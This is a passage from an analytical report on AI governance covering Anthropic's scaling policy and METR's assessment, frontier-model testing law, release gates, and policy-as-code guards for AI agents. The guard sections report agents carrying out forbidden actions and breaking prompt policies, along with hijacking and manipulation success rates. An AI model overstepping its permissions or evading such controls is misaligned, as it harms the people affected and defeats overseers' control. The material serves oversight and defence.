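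Attracting investment is a real benefit, especially for small firms, but it is weak evidence of safety. Investors fund companies they expect to grow, and a lender with a confusing product may grow quickly. Entering a sandbox could itself attract money by making a firm look officially approved, whatever its tests showed.

Selection also complicates the comparison, because the regulator chooses firms that seem promising and investors look for promising firms too. Comparing each firm with its own past removes differences that stay constant, such as a founder's reputation. It cannot fully remove differences in timing, because a firm may apply just when its product is ready, which is when it would have sought money anyway. The MHRA accepted about one applicant in seven for its second phase, so selection would also distort a simple comparison of its participants with other manufacturers. A regulator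 with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and follow both those admitted and those turned away.

No published study appears to have measured whether products that go through a sandbox cause fewer harms. Such a study would need several similar products in each group, and the Airlock has so far taken only a dozen products, of different kinds. If researchers compared just one product that had been through a sandbox with one that hadn't, any difference might come from the microphones, the hospitals or the underlying model. Collecting enough uses should be easier. Suppose note-taking software causes one serious incident per 10,000 consultations, and participation in a sandbox halves that rate. Researchers would need about 470,000 consultations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a product used as much as TORTUS would supply them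 in about nine weeks.

Researchers would also need reliable counts of incidents. The MHRA found in the pilot that clinicians and manufacturers underuse the official reporting systems, so a company that learned in the sandbox to report every fault could look more dangerous than a competitor that reported none.

It is also unknown whether the lessons reach firms that did not take part. This matters more, because most products will never enter a sandbox. Regulators have published material that other firms can use. Spain's AI agency, for example, drew on its sandbox to write public guides to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Download counts would not show whether the guides led anyone to build a safer product. For the Airlock, a regulator could ask the makers of other medical note-taking software whether they check notes for unsupported statements, then ask again a year later. The survey would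 cost little, and its first round could serve as a rough baseline because the TORTUS results were published recently, in July 2026.

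## Testing before the release of frontier models

The maker of TORTUS could test its product on medical consultations because the product has one use. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, has too many uses to validate each one. Its developer therefore also tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that tie these tests to decisions by setting capability thresholds and stating which safeguards the company will have in place once a model reaches them.

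### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers (programs that screen out dangerous requests and answers), access controls, red teaming, rewards for reporting ways around the safeguards, and protection against model theft.

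Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment should go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway.

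Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, so the pledge was less firm than it sounded.

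Anthropic says it made the change because one developer cannot control the total risk. If a careful company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

This reasoning is plausible, but it removes most of a release gate's force. Reaching a threshold now leads to more work on safeguards, more reporting and sometimes an outside review, but releases can continue. The exception is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. In that case, it undertakes to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. A company with close rivals would rarely have such evidence.

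### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under its policy, the company meets the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second route requires that the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

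In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms each triple the effective scale of training in a year, so together they multiply it by nine. Doubling the pace would fit two years of this progress into one, multiplying the effective scale by 81. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because researchers would still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

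The steps that the housing council used to make "accurate" testable also show how much of Anthropic's threshold an outsider can check.

| Step | Anthropic's threshold | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Faster AI progress brings other dangers sooner | The reasoning |
| Construct | The pace at which AI capabilities improve overall | The definition |
| Metric | The policy names none; Anthropic uses an index of benchmarks, among other evidence | The results of released models |
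| Threshold | Double the pace without significant help from AI | The definition, but not all the evidence for the baseline |
| Test procedure | The policy gives no fixed procedure | The parts of the analysis that the company lets others publish |
| Decision rule | Planned safeguards and reports, with no automatic pause | What later Risk Reports disclose |
| Named owner | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Who they are |

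The policy acknowledges that Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a fair description of the science, but it leaves decision-makers free to choose the evidence after seeing it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. The version of 10 November based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and dropped a sentence saying that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, in the system card (a safety report on a released model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that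 model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the card assesses one model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

It makes sense to let expectations count because a benchmark score appears after the research that produced the model, so a company that waited for a clear trend in scores would make its safety decisions late. But nobody outside the company can check an expectation without the forecast behind it, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when it expects it. The declaration carries more weight than a blog post because false statements in a prospectus can lead to legal liability, but investors may welcome the news that research is speeding up.

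The practical effect is also uncertain. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, test whether its methods for assessing Claude's behaviour work, and reach a state it calls "eyes on everything". In that state, it logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats from people or AI systems. It must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and omits important evidence. The policy counts a model as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether a declaration about future models triggers the review now. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

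### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, the independent evaluator whose sandbox guidance appeared earlier. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published five days before the declaration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

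METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

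*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was a single jump in capability and no lasting change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much less likely, but the public could not have measured those scores.

The result also depends on the baseline. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is now twice the old one, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives about 1.7, short of the doubling that the policy requires. If the pace is three times the old one, the same calculation gives 3 divided by 1.4, or about 2.1, which meets the threshold. METR's range includes both cases. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the policy as showing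 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, so even well-informed readers have to make a judgement.

Evaluators with access to private documents found a problem that readers of the public version could not have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Brinsa adds that the private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. Anthropic's public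 statement may have been correct, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, shows why the evidence for a conclusion needs checking even when the conclusion is correct. In a February report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It judged that the report's own evidence did not establish the conclusion. The staff survey behind the conclusion was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

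### The limits of METR's access

METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. A reader judging the declaration of 10 November would most want to see the forecasts.

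METR also relied on records and interviews. It did not use the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. A member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The larger conflict concerns future access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again, which gives even an unpaid evaluator a reason to soften its criticism.

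On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer cooperation, and METR staff now have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them have workspace and company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, commented that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody else could repeat METR's assessment from the published evidence.

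### Government testers

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had announced agreements with five developers, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Its British counterpart, AISI, also tests models by agreement. Both bodies can handle secret information and bring expertise on weapons and national security that a private evaluator may lack.

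| | METR at Anthropic | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data, private reports and staff | Models, including before release | Models, including before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off |
| Time | Eleven weeks | Depends on the agreement and the launch date | Depends on the agreement and the launch date |
| Independence | Takes no payment, but needs companies' goodwill | Belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry | Publicly funded, but needs companies' goodwill |
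| Publication | Chooses its conclusions; Anthropic may redact evidence | Publishes some evaluations | Publishes some evaluations |
| Power to stop a release | None | None of its own | None |

None of the three combines deep access with the freedom to publish and the power to act. AISI can find a serious problem and tell the developer before a launch, but the launch may still go ahead. Early access is still useful because a developer can often repair a safeguard in days once someone has shown how to break it. The benefit depends on the developer wanting to repair it and leaving enough time before the launch.

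### The law in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government access the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and treats the outcome as licensing in practice.

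A company will probably cooperate with "voluntary" testing if the department asking for it has just withdrawn a competitor's models. But the company will not know what result it has to achieve. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November.

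State law sets out its requirements more openly. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, companies design their own risk management under the law because they hold much of the expertise. They disclose evidence for it, and public bodies gain the means to verify their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, so it leaves many details open, including how specific a framework has to be.

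New York and Illinois have followed with their own laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

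Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, giving them access like METR's without needing an invitation. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

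### Who must measure, and what

The European Union imposes the clearest binding duty to evaluate models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model using state-of-the-art protocols, test it adversarially and document the results. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can impose fines.

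A simple way to compare these rules is to check whether each one specifies who must measure what.

| Rule | Who must measure | What they must measure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer | Systemic risk, with state-of-the-art protocols and adversarial tests |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Catastrophic risk, by methods it chooses and describes |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Severe risks, under a framework it writes |
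| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, with an independent auditor from 2028 | Severe risks, under a framework it writes and an auditor examines |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The government, if the company takes part | The government has not released the details |

All four laws name somebody, which many AI principles don't do. They are weaker on the second question because none gives a number comparable to the housing council's 1%, so a developer largely decides what counts as too dangerous. Even the EU's "state of the art" changes with the research. Leaving the limit open is reasonable while evaluators disagree about methods, but it makes the quality of outside review much more important.

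Most other countries have not got that far. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined legal texts from 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no such provision, they recorded the absence as a finding so that it would not be mistaken for missing data.

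Sixteen of the jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects, and eleven address all four. But only five have more than one provision on each subject, and only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. Prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement usually can't begin until harm has occurred.

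The study is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026. Its counts of provisions do not measure their effect, and one enforceable European duty could matter more than 50 paragraphs of guidance elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far that duty reaches beyond Europe. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. The other is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by market. If the second view is right, people in countries with no evaluation duty would still benefit from European testing, though their governments might not see the results.

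### Voluntary or mandatory testing

Companies can argue that testing should stay voluntary, and standards flexible, because test methods change fast. Voluntary access has also produced evidence that had not yet been obtained under any law. For example, Anthropic showed METR its internal training data with no known legal duty to do so. A company that expected every document to reach a regulator might also keep fewer documents.

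One argument for mandatory testing is that the companies that decline outside review may be those with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic reports that companies signing a White House accord have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge leaves them free to choose lenient ones. Anthropic's explanation for weakening its policy also supports a mandate. If a company cannot pause alone because its rivals would continue, a rule that binds all of them removes the problem. In the policy, Anthropic concludes that third-party oversight of all relevant frontier developers is probably the best way to carry out the policy's recommendations.

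Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to develop AI faster. That would harm Anthropic commercially, and it could also harm the public if faster AI development is itself the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the same argument would justify hiding the evidence whenever a company is close to the threshold, which is when outsiders most need it.

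A regulator could see the evidence without publishing it, as bank supervisors see confidential accounts. The public can tolerate more secrecy from an inspector with the power to act than from one who can only write a report. METR has no such power, so it depends on readers being able to judge its evidence. Mowshowitz endorses a more immediate remedy, a congressional subpoena for the full METR report and related material from Anthropic.

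Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. METR's eleven weeks amount to about 27 weeks of one person's work, plus the time of the Anthropic staff who answered questions, which costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The shortage of skilled evaluators is a bigger constraint than money, and few people may be able to carry out the audits Illinois requires in 2028. Rules that cover only the largest developers, such as New York's with its revenue limit, spare small firms the expense.

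Delay matters more. METR's review of the August report assessed models as of 15 July but was published 113 days after that date. If progress were twice as fast as before, a company would in that time have made more than seven months of progress at the old pace. A 30-day test would be quicker but much shallower. Evaluators who already work inside the company could follow a model through training and have most of their findings ready before the launch, which is a good argument for permanent access.

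They would also see models the company has not yet decided to release. A model can begin helping with research on its successor as soon as staff can use it, so a test just before public release comes too late to address the risk in Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic has already committed to reporting on some internally used models within 30 days of finding that they pose significantly greater risks. A legal duty to test before wide internal use would extend scrutiny of internal models to its rivals, and would probably catch more of this risk than a longer wait before the public launch.

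Mandatory testing alone would not remove conflicts of interest. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, much as METR has a reason to protect its access. A public body could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. It would also need some independence from ministers because, as happened in June, a government can remove a model from the market under criteria that outsiders cannot examine.

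A law could set a useful minimum without specifying the benchmarks. It could require every large developer to state its thresholds and metrics before testing, give the unredacted evidence to an evaluator it did not choose, and publish whether that evaluator agrees with the result. If the evaluator disagreed, the regulator could delay the release for a fixed period. Developers could still choose their methods and protect trade secrets, but they could no longer decide alone whether they had crossed their own thresholds.

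## Rules that software checks and enforces

Even when the law requires a stated threshold, people still have to act on the result. Policy as code automates part of this work. Someone writes a rule that a program can evaluate, and the program acts on the answer. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, uses three answers: allow the action, ask a person, or deny it. The housing council could apply such rules before it releases a new version of its chatbot, and again each time its agent tries to change a claim.

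### A release gate for the chatbot

Software teams usually publish new versions through a pipeline, a series of programs that build, test and install the software. A release gate stops the pipeline unless the required evidence exists. The council's gate could be this short:

```
RELEASE GATE (report, candidate, today)

  if any field of the report is missing            -> REFUSE
  if report.version differs from candidate.version -> REFUSE
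  if report.date is more than 30 days before today -> REFUSE
  if report.approver is not on the approvers list  -> REFUSE

  bound = upper_95_percent_bound(report.errors, report.answers)
  if bound >= 1%                                   -> REFUSE

  otherwise                                        -> RELEASE
```

Suppose the report is a week old, covers the right version and names the head of the benefits service. It shows 2 errors in 500 answers. The upper bound, calculated as in the section on test results, is about 1.25%, which is over the limit, so the gate blocks the release. The council's rules allow one addition of a fixed number of new questions, and the chatbot answers another 200 without an error. The new report shows 2 errors in 700 answers, the bound falls to about 0.90%, and the gate releases the chatbot. A gate that compared the observed error rate with the limit would have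 released the chatbot after the first 500 answers, when that rate was 0.4%.

The council would run this check separately for each group of users and add a line for its 85% minimum of usable answers. The gate should also confirm that the testers added questions no more than once.

Each condition can stop the release by itself. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) recommends such "hard blocks" because a combined score can hide an unacceptable defect. For example, high marks for speed and politeness could make up for wrong answers.

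The gate is reliable only if the people who can edit it are trustworthy. A manager's approval should come from an account only she can use, because anyone can type her name into a report. Someone who can raise the threshold in the code from 1% to 10% can release almost anything. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats a gate's tests and thresholds as part of the software supply chain. The council should require a second person to approve any change to them.

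### How well release gates have worked

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes four weeks of using such a gate on an internal marketing assistant. Whenever developers merged a change, the gate ran up to 133 test scenarios and checked five measures, including safety and speed. It passed 36 of 38 runs. In the two it rejected, only half the answers that needed a source cited one, below the minimum of 80%. Ordinary software tests would have let both versions through. But the gate rejected only the first two runs, so the study gives little evidence of how well it would catch a smaller fault.

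A simulation in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) gave less favourable results. An Italian consulting firm uses the paper's gate to assess systems that answer questions from clients' documents. The gate can promote a new version, send it to manual review, block it or mark it "not evaluable", and it never promotes a version when evidence is missing. In the simulation, the new version's pass rate was set five percentage points below the old one's, and both versions were tested on 20 to 200 cases. A naive gate, which tolerated an observed drop of up to three points, promoted 29.3–41.8% of the worsened versions, depending on the number of cases. The firm's gate, on its stricter setting, still promoted 22.2–35.1%. When quality had not changed, it sent 23.8–48.6% of new versions to review or blocked them.

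The improvement is modest partly because the gate promotes a version by default, unless it calculates at least a 40% probability that quality has dropped by more than three points. The council's gate blocks a version until the test has shown that errors are rare, which is safer but takes more questions.

Zeloni and colleagues also found that a gate may fail to detect a bad grader. They had a cheap AI model judge whether 1,200 answers agreed with their source documents. Its scores were always in the right format, but given one supported and one unsupported answer, it would have scored the supported one higher only about 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A stronger model reached 78%. The gate can automatically reject a malformed score, but detecting a grader this inaccurate would require comparing its scores with human marks.

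### One record change, step by step

A release gate is applied once per version, but an agent may act thousands of times a day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a gap between the policies people state when they design an agent and the controls that apply when it uses a tool. For example, giving the agent access to the claims system does not settle whether it should make a particular change.

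Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes closing this gap the way human institutions do. A prescription for a controlled drug requires separate authorities to confirm the patient's record, the doctor's registration and the absence of a dangerous interaction. Nobody has to inspect the doctor's reasoning. The paper works through prescribing and software deployment, but the same steps fit the tenant whose rent has gone up from £600 to £650:

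1. The agent declares its intent to change the rent on her claim from £600 to £650. A program called the hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects that evidence from independent services. The council's login service confirms that the tenant sent the request, the landlord's system confirms the new rent, and the claims system confirms that the claim is open and shows £600. Each service signs its statement with a secret cryptographic key. The signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time.
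3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and whether anything is missing. It then applies a fixed policy. The tenant must have sent the request, the claim must be open, and the claim number, old rent and new rent must match the declared ones. The hub refuses everything else.
4. If the policy allows the change, the hub makes it. The agent never holds a password that would let it do so alone.
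5. The hub records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log. Each entry includes a code calculated from earlier entries, so altering an old one breaks the chain.

| What goes wrong | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The agent invents the landlord's confirmation | The signature check, because the agent lacks the landlord's key |
| The agent reuses the confirmation of an earlier increase | The identifier, which belongs to another request |
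| The agent submits the evidence a week late | The expiry time |
| The landlord confirmed £640 | The policy, because the rents don't match |
| The landlord's system signs the wrong rent | Nothing |

A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement may still be false. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that facts can change between the check and the action, and that an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that the policy permits individually. The council must also decide which actions need these checks. Collecting evidence takes time, so the checks would make sense for changes to rents and bank details but not for looking up a claim. The system is a proof of concept without measured results.

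Refusing by default can also harm the tenant, who may go without £50 a month that she is owed if the landlord never replies. The council should send the case to an adviser after, say, two days, and let the adviser accept a signed tenancy agreement instead.

### What a proof covers

The council can check its policy far more thoroughly than it can check the model. The policy depends on five yes-or-no facts, so there are 32 possible combinations. A tester can run all 32 and confirm that the hub allows the change in exactly one, where all five answers are yes.

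Rules about amounts and dates have too many possible combinations to test one by one, but a mathematical proof can cover them all. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, designed a rule language called Cedar with such proofs in mind. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar's developers wrote a model of the rule engine in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved that the model has important correctness properties. The proof does not directly cover the software that customers run, which the developers test against the model.

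AWS also analyses the rules themselves. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a refund rule that nobody can satisfy because it requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. The analysis also shows when an edit permits more than before. Suppose the council changes "refuse if the rent rises by more than 10%" to "refuse if the rent rises by more than 10% and the claim is under a year old". The new rule lets more increases through, even though it looks stricter.

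In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard and proved that it allows an agent's action only when the formal policy does, regardless of what has happened before. They tested it with five models in simulated customer service. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the guard and none with it. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard only refused actions. When it also told the agent which rule it had broken, the share fell to 70.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

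The proof assumes that the guard receives accurate facts and that every consequential action passes through it. The proof does not cover the model's judgement. In a separate set of tests, attacks meant to make the agent write something harmful still succeeded 30.2% of the time in customer service and travel, compared with 41.0% without the guard. No permission check would stop the council's chatbot from misstating the savings limit, because a wrong answer is text and involves no action. The council still needs its 700 marked answers to check for such errors.

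A guard can also block useful work. In the same tests, the agents had permission to read records but not to change them. The success rate of direct attempts to hijack them fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks they completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Results from live systems are scarcer. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) reports a live test that offered a $5,000 bounty for manipulating an agent. People succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Each check took a median of 53 milliseconds, so speed is only a minor concern. AWS has offered a similar check to all its customers since March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's explanation of the design gives no figures on how often the check stops a bad action or blocks a good one.

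### Rules written as prompts

Many organisations instead put their rules in a prompt, which the model reads before it starts work. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026) examined 34 public files that tell coding agents how to behave. Three AI models graded each file on whether it defined success, gave quality criteria, set limits on the task, distinguished kinds of data and required a final check. Each item earned 0, 0.5 or 1 point.

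The files' average total score out of 5 was 2.24 from Claude, 2.51 from OpenAI's Codex and 3.68 from Gemini. The paper's headline figure, that 37% fell below the threshold for completeness, refers to 38 of 102 gradings, although the conclusion presents it as a share of the files. Claude graded 50% of the files below the threshold, while Gemini graded 15% below it. The scoring guide sets the threshold at 3.0, but the results use 2.5. The top-scoring file was Zietsman's own, which the paper discloses. A more reliable finding is that all three graders rated the files weakest on how to treat different kinds of data.

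These scores describe what the files contain, but an agent may disobey even a complete prompt. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a simulated airline agent its policy in a prompt, and 66.3% of the changes it made broke that policy. When they turned the policy into rules that a program enforced outside the model, the figure fell to 2.6%. For a retail agent, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. A more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation would reduce the airline agent's initial figure to 36.8%. The agents ran on a fairly small model, and the strongest current models may follow prompts more reliably.

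A prompt is still useful for giving the agent the rules in advance, so that it attempts fewer forbidden actions, and for requesting behavior that a permission check cannot enforce, such as patience with a distressed tenant.

### Rules that resist coding

Suppose the council may backdate a late claim if the tenant had a "good reason" for the delay. Nobody can list every good reason in advance, and words like "reasonable" are useful in law because they let officials respond to cases lawmakers did not foresee. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) discusses this problem using the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover a toy car.

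They would use a program to calculate deadlines, which it can do with certainty. On questions of judgement, the program can check only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps follow from one another. For the council, the software would work out how late the claim is and keep the case open until an adviser had recorded a decision, the reason and the evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a similar view among Australian commentators, who say that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code.

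The boundary can move as decisions accumulate. If advisers always accept a hospital stay as a good reason, the council can add that rule to the code and ask the hospital for a signed confirmation. A reason no adviser has considered would still go to a person. But escalation works only in moderation. AWS warns of "approval fatigue", and an adviser who gets 200 requests a day will probably start approving them unread.

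A more immediate danger is that software enforces a wrong rule as strictly as a right one, even when a clerk would notice the mistake. Yu and colleagues had a language model translate a telephone company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them. It would have blocked 47 of 49 requests in conversations that the agent had handled successfully. A rule for the retailer required customers to identify themselves before the agent used any tool, including the tools that identify customers.

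Yu and colleagues found the payment error by replaying old conversations through the new rules. The council could do the same with last year's claims. Automatic checks of the rules' structure caught the identification error, and they repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. But these checks don't show whether a well-formed rule means what the law means. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three of the four AI translations that passed initial acceptance contained silent errors of meaning, and some of the tests were wrong too. The council should therefore have someone who did not write the code prepare test cases from the law.

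France's experience shows that this work is manageable. Merigoux (2022), one of the creators of Catala, a programming language for statutes, reports that encoding the country's housing benefit took one and a half to two person-months. A lawyer and a programmer worked side by side to turn 106 pages of legal text into 7,000 lines of code. Such care matters because programmers make policy without noticing. *Rules, Computation and Politics* reconstructed the French calculation and found places where developers had simplified the law, left it imprecise or hidden part of it. If the council publishes its code, tenants' advisers can look for such choices and challenge them.

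Exceptions make the code harder to maintain. The savings limit has one for certain pensioners, and lawmakers may add others every year. Catala lets programmers attach exceptions to a general rule, much as statutes do. If one exception applies, the program uses it. If two apply, it reports a conflict instead of choosing between them, and if no rule covers the case, it reports a gap. The council could send both kinds of case to an adviser. Ten yes-or-no exceptions have only 1,024 combinations, so a program can check them all for conflicts before one affects a tenant.

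Some cases of hardship will still not fit any exception. A senior adviser should be able to override the software if she records her reason. If advisers keep overriding the same rule, the council should rewrite it.

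## Test records, audits and re-testing after change

A release gate can check that a test report is complete, recent and approved, but it can't check that the report is true. Suppose the housing council tells tenants that its chatbot misstates a rule in fewer than 1% of eligibility answers. To check this claim, an auditor who had no part in the test needs a record that lets her recount the errors, repeat the test and see who accepted the result.

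| What the council keeps | Its entry for the chatbot | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Fewer than 1 in 100 eligibility answers misstate a rule, with a date before the test | Whether anyone loosened the limit after seeing the score |
| System version | The model, its instructions and settings, and the benefit rules it consults | Whether the website runs what the council tested |
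| Test data | 700 past enquiries and the method of drawing them | Whether they resemble what tenants ask |
| Procedure | The marking guide and the names of the markers | Whether she would give the same marks |
| Raw results | Every answer, with each adviser's mark | The number of errors |
| Uncertainty | An upper bound of 0.90%, with the formula | The arithmetic |
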